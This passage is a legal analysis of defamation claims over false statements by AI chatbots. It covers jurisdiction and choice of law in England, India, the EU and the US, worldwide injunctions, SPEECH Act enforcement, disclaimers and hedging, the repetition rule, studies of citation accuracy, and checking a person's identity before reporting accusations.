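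*Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) limited claimants' choice of court. A Swedish trade association had put an Estonian company on an online blacklist. The EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant can't seek correction or removal of a statement in every country where it is readable, because a web page is the same everywhere. The claimant must go to a court that can deal with all the damage, such as one in the country where the claimant has its centre of interests. For a company, that is where it does most of its business, which in this case was probably Sweden. The reasoning fits a chatbot less well, since a developer can block an answer for users in one country and leave it available in others.

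These rules apply only to defendants based in the EU. National law determines whether a court can hear a case against an American company, and in Campact's case against xAI the Hamburg court relied on a German-language post aimed at German users, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

### Can A sue in Mumbai?

India's Code of Civil Procedure gives the example of someone who lives in Delhi and publishes defamatory statements in Calcutta. The victim may sue in either city. The example does not mention where the victim lives, so victims cannot sue in a city just because they live there.

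The best guide to how an Indian court would treat a foreign developer is the news agency ANI's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is mainly about copyright. ANI sued in Delhi in November 2024 over OpenAI's use of its reports. It also alleged that ChatGPT had attributed invented material to it, including, according to Quinn Emanuel, an interview or podcast appearance by a political figure that never took place. This allegation also concerns ANI's reputation, because a news agency depends on people trusting what appears under its name.

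OpenAI objected to the Delhi High Court's jurisdiction at the first hearing, as the court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024) records. It later pointed out that its servers were in the United States and that ChatGPT's terms of use send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. In the court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal rejected the objection on July 24 because ANI had its main office in Delhi, OpenAI offered its services to people there, and ChatGPT had produced the disputed answers there in response to ANI's prompts.

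Only the second reason clearly helps A. The first rests partly on a special rule in the Copyright Act that lets owners sue where they do business, and defamation law has no such rule. The third would not help A if A typed the question, because an answer that only its subject has read is not yet published.

The terms of use should not be an obstacle, since A never agreed to them. ANI similarly argued that its rights did not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users. Someone who uses the company's products may be in a weaker position. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft over the summary that confused him with a convicted man, and Quinn Emanuel reports that an American court sent his claim to private arbitration in October 2024.

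Justice Bansal found only provisionally that Indian courts can hear such cases, although Chambers presents his Delhi ruling as settling the point. He had three questions about copyright and one about jurisdiction before him, and he did not decide the complaint about invented material.

In another Delhi case, Sameer Wankhede, a government official who lives in Mumbai, sued Netflix over his alleged portrayal in a series. According to LiveLaw, the court repeated that people cannot sue wherever they like merely because online material is accessible there. A should therefore sue in Mumbai rather than Delhi, and find someone in Mumbai who has read the accusation. Without such a reader, A could argue that the developer sells subscriptions in Mumbai and that the damage to A's practice occurred there, but the developer would reply that the only known publication took place in London.

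### Which country's law does the court apply?

A court with the power to hear a case will not necessarily apply its own law to all of it. In ANI's case, AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) distinguishes the court's power over OpenAI from the question of whether Indian copyright law covers training on foreign servers. Justice Bansal provisionally thought it could, because the training began with access to material from India. On November 21, 2026, OpenAI asked the court to rule that it could not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ANI had already appealed against the judge's refusal to grant it an injunction. Both matters were due to be heard on December 5, and no outcome is publicly known. The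 place of training matters much less in defamation, where the wrong is communicating the answer.

An English judge would apply English law to what the user read in London. For an answer read abroad, a claimant can normally recover in England only if the publication was unlawful under both English law and the law of the place where it happened. Parliament abolished this common law rule for most civil wrongs in 1995 but kept it for defamation. If A also claimed for readers in New York, the judge in London might have to decide whether the developer had been negligent, since American law requires fault. Most claimants avoid this problem by suing only over readers in England.

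An Indian court would apply Indian law to publication in India. Indian judges have few precedents on defamation entirely abroad, so it is hard to predict which law a court in Mumbai would choose if the London user were the only reader.

The EU's regulation on which law governs civil wrongs excludes defamation, so each country uses its own rule. Germany normally applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, but the claimant can choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. A person in Munich would choose German law over American law for the reasons given earlier. However, the Court of Justice also held in *eDate* that, with some exceptions, an online service established in one member state should not face stricter requirements in another than its home law imposes. An Irish subsidiary could try to use that rule to limit its liability in Germany.

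A could also sue in the developer's home state, whose courts would clearly have jurisdiction over the company. But American courts apply constitutional protections for speech even when the claimant is foreign. Morarji Desai, a former prime minister of India, sued the journalist Seymour Hersh in Chicago for writing that Desai had been a paid CIA informant. The court required Desai to prove actual malice, and a jury found for Hersh in 1989. A is a private person and would probably need to prove only negligence.

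### How far can an order reach?

An injunction is an order to a person or company, so a court can in principle forbid an answer in every country where the developer operates. Courts disagree about when to do this, and three decisions from autumn 2019 set out the main positions.

*Google v CNIL* arose after the French data protection authority fined Google for removing links about people only from its European sites. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not require removal worldwide. Google had to remove the links from its sites for all member states and seriously discourage users in Europe from getting around the removal. The Court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal, once it has weighed privacy against freedom of information.

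Nine days later, the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. A Facebook user had called the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. The Court held that EU law did not prevent an Austrian judge from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, subject to international law. The order could also cover identical posts, and posts with essentially the same message if Facebook could find them without judging each one afresh. The two decisions are consistent, because in both the Court left national courts and authorities to decide whether to make worldwide orders.

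The reach of the Delhi High Court's order in *Swami Ramdev v Facebook* depended on where the material was uploaded. Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, complained about a video based on a book critical of him. Facebook, Google and Twitter were willing to block it in India, but he wanted it removed worldwide. Justice Prathiba Singh ordered the platforms to remove worldwide any copies uploaded from India, and to block copies uploaded from abroad only for users in India. She reasoned that the platforms had to remove an upload from the whole network it had reached, and that people in India could easily evade a local block. Facebook's appeal appears to be still pending.

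It is unclear how that distinction applies to a chatbot, because nobody uploads the answer. A computer in the United States generates it in response to a question typed in London. Nothing here comes from India, so an Indian judge who followed *Ramdev* would probably order the developer to block the answer only in India, and the next prospective client in London could still read it.

A worldwide order would help A much more, and the main objection to such orders is weak in A's case. The objection is that if every court could control what the whole world reads, the most restrictive law would prevail everywhere. A South Korean court, for example, could stop Americans from reading a true report. But nobody benefits from reading about a conviction that does not exist. The objection is much stronger for M, the minister, because a worldwide order from an English court would take away an answer about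 an unproven bribe, even though American law protects that answer.

Courts in other countries may also refuse to enforce an order. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), a case about stolen trade secrets, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California held that the order could not be enforced in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230.

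### Will an American court enforce the judgment?

Ehrenfeld's case also helped lead the U.S. Congress to pass the Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act (SPEECH Act) in 2010. Under the Act, American courts may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the winner can show three things.

First, the winner must prove that the foreign law protected free speech in that case at least as much as American law would have, or that an American court would have found the defendant liable anyway. Second, the foreign court's power over the defendant must satisfy American standards of due process. Third, a judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230.

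An English judgment for A would fail the comparison of laws, because the developer had to prove truth and A did not have to prove fault. A would instead have to show that an American court would also have held the developer liable. The English judge would probably have made no finding about negligence, so A would need to prove it for the first time in the United States. A claimant who expects to enforce a judgment against American assets should therefore gather evidence of the developer's negligence from the start, even though the English court does not require it.

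A should be able to satisfy the due process requirement if the developer sells its product in Britain and the user was there. A would find it harder to defend a Mumbai judgment based on one reader in London. Section 230 probably would not protect the developer if its model invented a conviction, for the reasons given earlier.

Winning by default abroad does little to make a defamation judgment enforceable in the United States. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), the owners of a Canadian hotel had won a judgment in Canada against a Mississippi blogger who did not defend himself. A US federal appeals court refused to enforce it because the owners could not show either that Canadian law protected speech as well as American law does or that a Mississippi court would have found him liable.

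The developer does not lose these protections by defending itself abroad. It can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable before A tries to enforce it, though the developer then has to prove that it is unenforceable. If A tries to enforce the judgment and loses on one of the Act's grounds, A will normally have to pay the developer's legal fees, which could easily exceed the damages.

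The Act defines defamation to include similar claims about false statements that cause distress, and it defines courts to include administrative bodies. A final decision by a European data protection authority about an invented crime might therefore fall under the Act, even though the GDPR is not a defamation law.

The SPEECH Act does not protect assets outside the United States. If A won in London, English courts could seize money that the developer kept in Britain or that British customers owed it. They could not simply take the assets of a British subsidiary, which is a separate company. A large developer with staff and customers in a country also has strong reasons to obey its courts. The Act matters most for companies that do little business abroad and would lose little by ignoring a foreign judgment.

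Whether a judgment can be enforced in another country depends on the two countries involved. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments excludes defamation, so it would not help A enforce an English judgment in France. Britain and India have an older arrangement for enforcing each other's money judgments, but an English court would still check whether the developer had been present in India or had agreed to the Indian court's jurisdiction.

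### What can the model know about any of this?

A model can rarely tell which of these laws will apply when it writes an answer.

| Fact | Why it matters | What the model usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Publication takes place where someone reads the answer | At most a rough location, if the product supplies one |
| Where other readers are | English courts compare publication across countries | Nothing, since only the company has the records |
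| Where the subject lives | EU claimants can usually sue at home | A guess based on its training text or search results |
| The language of the answer | It can suggest which country the answer was aimed at | The language itself, but not the country |

English is the least useful language for working out where a user is, because people use it in London, Mumbai and New York. German narrows the possibilities, but a German speaker may live in Vienna or Zurich. A user's network address can be misleading if they are travelling or using a service that disguises their location. When another company builds the model into its own product, it may not pass on the user's location.

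The subject's location is hardest to know in the cases that matter most. If the model has confused A with a convicted accountant of the same name in Manchester, it will probably also place A in Manchester. A rule requiring the model to be careful about people in India would then fail to protect A.

Some of the relevant facts do not exist when the model writes its answer. The user in London may forward the answer to one of A's clients in Mumbai the next day, which could give A a claim in India.

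## Do hedges and disclaimers help?

Cautious wording may not protect a developer that can't predict whose law will apply. Disclaimers have helped a developer win one case, in Georgia. A hedge is more useful to readers than a disclaimer because it shows them which claim to doubt, but a hedged accusation can still be defamatory. If a model says "A may have a conviction for fraud", A, the accountant, could lose a client almost as easily as if it had said "A has a conviction for fraud".

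The same disclaimer appears beside every answer, whether the subject is the boiling point of water or A's criminal record, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are reliable. A hedge applies to a single claim, as in "A is a chartered accountant, but I don't know whether A has ever faced disciplinary action."

### What courts have made of disclaimers

| Case or country | Effect of the disclaimers | Reason |
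|---|---|---|
| *Walters*, Georgia | Helped OpenAI win | The user had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up |
| *Starbuck*, Delaware | Left for later | The judge had no evidence of what the notices said or who saw them |
| *Keene*, Illinois | Left for later | No notice appeared in test searches by the claimant's lawyer |
| The Munich publisher's case | Court rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI text | The summary was a complete statement with no warning in its text |
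| England | No known ruling | |

In *Walters*, Judge Cason relied on the warnings when she held that the output did not state facts to this particular user. Loeb & Loeb notes that she also counted them as evidence against negligence. Eric Goldman, an American law professor, points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers are always enough, nobody can win this kind of lawsuit. Courts are unlikely to go that far, just as they have never excused a newspaper because it was known to make mistakes.

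Walters tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he argued that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information. But a company can expect some errors without knowing that a particular accusation is false.

In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In Delaware it argued that its disclaimers counted against actual malice. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that a company deliberately built its AI to defame someone. A disclaimer is better evidence of what a reader understood than of what the company's staff knew. If Google's lawyers had already read a complaint about an accusation,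 a notice telling users to double-check answers would not change what the lawyers knew.

An English court would probably separate what the words mean from whether the reader believed them, two questions that Judge Cason considered together. English judges decide meaning by imagining an ordinary reasonable reader and looking only at the words in their context (Chamberlain, 2026, in *Pearson v Chief Constable of Essex Police & another*), so the real reader's experience with chatbots would not affect it. A warning directly beside the answer might count as context, but a clause in the terms of use probably would not. Whether the real reader believed the accusation would matter later, when the claimant had to prove serious harm. Tedone expects that as people trust AI more, they will be more likely to take its answers as fact despite disclaimers.

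### Why "I think" is not enough

In 1975 an Ohio newspaper columnist wrote that everyone at a high school wrestling match knew in their hearts that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied at a hearing about a brawl there. The newspaper argued that this was only an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion does not automatically protect it. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied, and it can do as much damage as "John Jones is a liar." The Court also found that evidence could settle whether Milkovich had lied under oath.

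"I think A has a conviction for fraud" has the same problem. A conviction is a matter of record, so a user may reasonably suppose the model has read about it. American courts do protect obvious guesswork. In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court said a statement is not actionable if the speaker is plainly offering a theory or surmise rather than claiming to know the facts. A hedge therefore helps more when the model also makes clear that it has no information behind the guess. But without such information, the model has no good reason to guess that A has a conviction.

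German law also generally treats a conclusion as an opinion if an average reader would recognise it as conjecture, but a hedge does not make up for a false fact elsewhere in the same answer. In one summary, Google claimed only that there were "indications" of scams, and in the other it described its list of accusations as features of a "suspected" scam. Munich Regional Court I nevertheless forbade Google to state that there were indications of scams by the publisher. The judges accepted that the central accusation was an opinion, but it rested on a nonexistent connection with other companies.

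### Three versions of the answer about M

In June 2000 the British newspaper The Sun reported that police were investigating a nurse over the deaths of 18 terminally ill children. The police later concluded they had no grounds to suspect her of hastening any of the deaths. She sued, and the newspaper tried to prove that there had been reasonable grounds to suspect her, relying on what colleagues and others had told investigators. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence. In that case, *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd*, Brooke (2002) distinguished three meanings an accusation can have, which English lawyers now call the Chase levels. The answer that the minister M took a bribe can be rewritten at each level.

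| Meaning | Answer about M | What the developer would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "M took a bribe." | M took the bribe |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect that M took a bribe." | Facts that made the suspicion reasonable when the model gave the answer |
| Grounds to investigate | "The anti-corruption agency is investigating whether M took a bribe." | There were grounds to investigate M |

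The developer can't prove guilt. Reasonable suspicion is easier to prove, but the evidence must normally concern something M did. An unexplained payment from a company shortly before M gave it a contract might be enough, but other people's suspicions would not be. Brooke accepted that strong circumstantial evidence might also be enough. The developer could not rely on anything that happened after the model answered.

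If the model refers only to an investigation, the existence of an official inquiry may be sufficient proof, according to Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay*. The inquiry must be real, so a model that invents one to make its answer sound cautious is still fabricating a claim.

Hedging words do not reliably move an answer to a lower level. Nelsons' *Defamation* gives "X is linked to the theft" as an example of a statement that there are reasonable grounds to suspect X. A model that describes M as "linked to a bribery scandal" may therefore have to be right about more than whether a scandal existed. "M reportedly took a bribe" may still mean that M is guilty, because English law does not let a speaker escape liability by adding "I have been told that". Judges consider the whole answer and can find meanings that fall between the levels.

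*Pearson* shows how much the words around an allegation can affect its meaning. In November 2024 Essex Police issued a statement about an unnamed woman they had invited to an interview over a social media post. Allison Pearson, a newspaper columnist, sued for libel, arguing that the statement meant there were proper grounds to suspect her of inciting racial hatred. The judge, Chamberlain, held that it meant only that there were grounds to investigate, partly because the police had called it an "investigative stage review – nothing more". Local Government Lawyer reports that he still found this meaning defamatory at common law.

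Eight days after the first statement, the police added that they had closed the case and would take no further action. Chamberlain called this a "complete antidote" and held that the updated statement was not defamatory. The police had not declared the woman innocent, but he thought ordinary readers know that the police do not make such declarations.

Whenever a model mentions an investigation, it should therefore include the outcome. This is difficult if the investigation ended after the developer collected the training text. "The agency is investigating M" may have been accurate then and false by the time a user reads it. Because an English court judges each publication by the facts at the time of that publication, the developer could not defend a new answer by showing that the statement used to be true. The model could give the date of its information or search for a newer report.

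In the United States, M would have to prove falsity and actual malice whichever version the model gave, so the choice of version matters less. It could still determine the outcome of cases like the two lawsuits described in Reason that allege AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. A model can do this by reporting a suspicion as a finding of guilt.

### Denials that plant a suspicion

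A denial can itself cast suspicion, as India's illustration about Z and the stolen watch suggests. A user who asks only who A is, and reads that there is no evidence A was ever convicted of fraud, may wonder whether there was reason to suspect A.

Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) measured this effect in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* by showing people newspaper headlines about strangers and asking for their impressions. Some headlines made an accusation, such as a link with the Mafia. Others phrased an accusation as a question, denied one, or reported something neutral, such as the person's arrival in a city. The questions did almost as much damage as the accusations. The denials did less, but still left a worse impression than the neutral headlines.

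A denial is more useful when the user has already heard the accusation. If someone asks whether A was convicted of fraud, "I found no record of a conviction" answers the question and may correct a rumour. But the model must not say this unless it has searched. "There is no evidence" can mean that someone looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody looked, and a reader can't tell which. A model that hasn't searched should say it doesn't know and explain where the user can check.

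The Munich judges explained that under German law, a claim "between the lines" is unlawful only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. A single unprompted denial about A would probably not meet that test, but it would still be a poor answer because it introduces an accusation that nobody had made.

### How readers respond to doubt

Experiments suggest that people take notice when a chatbot expresses doubt, and that the wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

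*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared how often models were right with how often people expected them to be right. People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people got better at judging which answers to trust. Developers should therefore be wary of a long, detailed biography with one short hedge at the end.

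General warnings have worked less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions and numerical estimation tasks. Each person answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had uncertain passages highlighted, and some left out the direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance on the model but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, which matters because people who become more suspicious of everything will reject true answers as well as false ones.

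Clayton and colleagues (2020) found much the same with false news headlines in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, a study of about 3,000 Americans. A general warning about misleading articles slightly reduced belief in false headlines, but it also reduced belief in true ones. Labels on particular headlines worked better. Without a label, 29% of people thought a false headline was accurate, compared with 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with a "Rated false" label.

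These studies support hedging over disclaimers, but most of them covered medicine, general knowledge or the news. Accusations may be harder to discount. A person choosing between two accountants loses little by avoiding the one who "may" have a conviction, so even a reader who understands the hedge might act as though the accusation were true.

### Training a model to hedge each claim

Ordinary training can teach models to sound more certain than they should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people who rate answers for training tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

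To correct this, a developer first needs to estimate how likely each claim in an answer is to be true. The developer can have the model answer the same question many times and count how often the claim appears, ask the model for a probability, or measure the model's internal activity. Each claim needs its own estimate because the model's answer about A's profession may be almost certain to be right while its answer about A's criminal record is a guess.

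The developer then tests these estimates on thousands of claims with known answers. If, for example, 70% of the claims with an estimate near 0.9 are true, the model should describe such claims as "probably" true, not "almost certainly" true. The developer should also ask readers what odds they associate with each phrase, since people interpret words such as "probably" differently.

Training can reward the match directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had a model state a probability, q, with each answer and gave it this reward:

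reward = c − (q − c)²

Here, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that has a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. Stating the actual probability p always gives the best average score, which is p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. On one set of questions that required combining facts from several articles, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 3 percentage points for a model rewarded this way, compared with 37 points for a similarly accurate model rewarded only for correct answers.

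In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to express its confidence in ordinary prose. They rewarded the model based on how well a simulated reader could use its text to estimate the answers to related questions. The method also improved calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) in biographies of people, even though the training had not included that task.

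A calibrated model can still be unhelpful if it hedges every claim equally. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about people, half with a 95% chance of being true and half with a 45% chance, so about 700 are true. If it adds "probably" to all 1,000 and readers take that to mean 70%, its wording is correct on average, but readers can't tell the strong claims from the weak ones. A disclaimer has the same defect. The squared penalty in Damani's formula discourages uniform hedging, because the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% every time and about 0.15 for stating 95% or 45% as appropriate.

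Calibration also doesn't determine whether a model should mention a claim at all. "There is a 5% chance that A has a conviction for fraud" could be perfectly calibrated and still do A serious harm. If silence scores zero, the formula rewards such answers, because an honest 5% scores slightly more than zero. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for when to leave an accusation out.

Finally, the developer should test public figures and private people separately. Suppose a model describes 1,000 claims as "very likely", which readers take to mean 90%. If 855 of 900 claims about public figures are true, but only 45 of 100 claims about private people are, the overall rate is exactly 90%, yet a "very likely" claim about a private person is more likely to be false than true. To detect this, the developer needs an answer key for people who are barely documented, perhaps with the help of volunteers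 who agree to check what the model tells users about them.

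## How should a model use and cite sources about a person?

A citation shows readers where a claim came from, so they can check it. The law in many countries treats someone who repeats an accusation much like the person who first made it, so a citation is not a defence in itself. A citation is also misleading if the page is about someone else with the same name or doesn't support the claim, so a model has to check both before citing it.

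### Repeating an accusation

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported that A, the accountant, has a conviction for fraud, and a model answers, "According to the newspaper, A has a conviction for fraud." The answer describes the report accurately, but under the English "repetition rule" the developer would have to prove the conviction, not just that the article exists. According to the *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), the Act preserves this rule by making the truth defence depend on the accusation the words convey. Adding "alleged" or "claimed" is unlikely to protect a publisher, as Jaffa Law's *One-all at half-time in Mike Ashley v Times Newspapers Ltd* explains.

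The Court of Appeal defended the rule in *Mark v Associated Newspapers* (2002), a claim by a former nanny to Tony Blair's children. According to Press Gazette, the judges thought it would be "a fiction" to treat reports of other people's accusations as incapable of harming a reputation. They were right about how readers react, because a client who reads about A's supposed conviction will probably go elsewhere whether or not the answer names a newspaper. The rule can still seem harsh on people who name their sources honestly.

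However, judges consider the rule alongside other factors when deciding what a passage means, as in a case that Foubister (2017) describes. An answer that includes a denial and the outcome of an investigation may therefore convey something less than guilt.

American law has a similar rule, but it is much less severe because the plaintiff must prove fault. Since a Florida decision in 1933, many courts have held that a newspaper is not negligent if it reprints a reputable news agency's story without reason to doubt it. No known decision extends this to a language model. In India, section 356 covers anyone who "makes or publishes" an accusation, so it also covers someone who repeats one, unless an exception applies.

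### Reports that the law protects

All three countries limit the repetition rule by protecting some accurate reports. Without such limits, newspapers could hardly cover a trial, since every prosecution begins with an unproven accusation.

| Type of report | United States | England | India (criminal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and accurate report of a court case | Generally protected, though the details vary by state | Fully protected if prompt; later reports lose protection if the publisher acted with malice | Not an offence if substantially true |
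| Neutral report of someone's accusation | Only some courts protect it | Can be part of the public interest defence | No well-established separate defence |
| Other reports in the public interest | Claimant must prove fault | Publisher must show a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest | Publisher usually needs to show good faith |

A report of a court case loses this protection if it gets the result wrong. In 1967 Time magazine reported that a Florida judge had granted Russell Firestone a divorce because of his wife's cruelty and adultery, but the judge had not found that she committed adultery. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), the US Supreme Court refused to give inaccurate court reports special constitutional protection, although the wife still had to prove fault. A model makes the same kind of mistake if it reports a charge as a conviction.

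A publisher can also lose its legal protection by leaving out the source. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a magazine could not claim to have reported an official record when its article did not attribute the statement to one. Attribution is therefore sometimes necessary for protection, though it is not sufficient.

England's strongest protection, absolute privilege, covers fair and accurate reports that appear soon after a hearing. The 2013 Act extended the circumstances in which publishers can use it, according to its explanatory notes. A chatbot usually answers months or years later, so its developer would have to rely on a weaker privilege, which does not protect malicious publication. The weaker privilege also excludes material published to the public that is not of public interest and does not benefit the public, so it might not cover an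 answer about a gardener's old conviction.

India's exception for court reports doesn't require good faith, and unlike the truth exception, it doesn't require public benefit. It could therefore protect a model that accurately tells a curious neighbour about A's 30-year-old conviction for theft, if a judge accepted that the answer was a report of a court's decision.

Neutral reporting, which English lawyers call "reportage", matters most for M, the minister accused of taking a bribe. The explanatory notes describe it as reporting attributed allegations without adopting them. The Daily Telegraph lost this protection after publishing documents from Baghdad that appeared to show payments to George Galloway, then an MP. In 2006 the Court of Appeal agreed that the newspaper had adopted the allegations instead of just reporting them. A model could make the same mistake by calling the evidence against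 M "damning", even if it cited a source after every sentence.

Gale (2015), in *Qualified privilege in defamation and the evolution of the doctrine of reportage*, argues that the 2013 Act codified this doctrine only in part. Inforrm (2013) also thought it debatable how the doctrine fits the Act's wider test. Neutrality excuses the developer only from verifying the accusation, so the developer would still need to reasonably believe that the answer about M was in the public interest.

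In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a US federal appeals court protected The New York Times's neutral reporting of a conservation group's accusation that certain scientists were paid to lie about pesticides. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected this protection in 2004, and other courts remain divided. Even where courts reject it, the developer is usually protected because M must prove actual malice.

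### How often cited pages support the answer

These protections require accuracy, and AI summaries often depart from the pages they cite. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular US searches in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages its overview cited. The last column below applies their categories to an invented claim that A was convicted of fraud in 2019.

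| Result | Share of claims | What it would mean for the claim about A |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page reports the conviction and the year |
| Vague | 4.4% | A page supports the claim only in less specific terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | One page reports a conviction and another an acquittal |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A page reports that the jury acquitted A |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions a conviction |

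The last three categories add up to about 11%. Because a typical overview made 12 claims, 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Citing more credible websites made little difference, so restricting a model to good newspapers won't alone solve the problem.

The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the researchers saved the pages. But just over half of the searches were about sport, and popular searches rarely concern people like A, so the study does not measure how often Google misreports a private person's record.

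Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much worse results for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for their automatic checker's mistakes, they estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Health had been the best category in the earlier study, at almost 95%, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Agnoli and Barna's team used much longer questions, averaging 44 words, and the two studies' checkers worked differently. Xu's team also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if that page wasn't linked to the claim.

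The riskiest health questions were the most likely to get an overview with no sources. Overviews whose citations supported them were no more medically accurate than the rest. A cited page may itself be wrong, and a model can also attach the wrong citation to a true statement.

Answers about the news have had similar problems. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%.

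The broadcasters tested free versions of the chatbots that are now well out of date, and asked them to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. That instruction may have caused some sourcing errors, because a chatbot might attribute a fact to the requested broadcaster after finding it elsewhere. The journalists were also judging how well the chatbots treated their own employers' work. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since its earlier test.

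No later edition is known, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A smaller British project has since tested newer chatbots. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking them 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

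Readers are unlikely to catch these errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. The Munich judges ruled that Google was not excused just because readers could have followed its links.

### Checking the person and the claim

Suppose a user asks a model with web search whether A, an accountant in Leeds, has a criminal record. Forty people in Britain share A's name, and a court convicted one of them of fraud in 2019.

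The model should first establish which person the user means. The question includes a profession and a city, and a professional register might add an employer and the year A qualified. If a user gives only a name, the model should ask for more details instead of choosing the person with the most search results.

A matching name is very weak evidence. If each of the 40 people who share the name is equally likely to be the person convicted, the chance that it is A is 1 in 40. If the news report places the defendant in Leeds, where A and three of the others live, the chance is still only 1 in 4, so a model that required just the name and city to match would accuse the wrong person three times out of four.

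The model therefore needs a detail that separates A from the other three. If the report describes the defendant as a 61-year-old builder and the register shows that A qualified as an accountant at 23 and has practised ever since, the report is almost certainly about someone else. If the report gives no age or occupation, the lack of a conflict does not establish a match. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026), Ashley MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google alleged an even cruder mistake, in which the AI Overview confused him with someone who shared only his surname.

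English law gives developers a good reason to include distinguishing details even when they have the right person. A newspaper reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman, but a hairdresser of the same name and about the same age also lived in Camberwell. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), the Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to the hairdresser, although the jury had awarded him only a farthing. Adding "barman" would have helped prevent the confusion.

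Next, the model should search for A by profession, city and employer, and search for the alleged crime separately. If it searches only for A's name and "fraud", it will mostly find the builder. The model also can't tell from the number of results which person they describe.

A model should prefer court records and established news outlets to social media posts and websites that copy other people's articles. Ten pages that repeat one news report count as one source. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that chatbots may cite a page that merely cites the original, or attribute made-up answers to a real source, so the model should open the original where it can. If it finds no record of a conviction, it can't conclude that there isn't one, because Britain has no public register of everyone's criminal convictions and German courts normally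 remove names from the judgments they publish.

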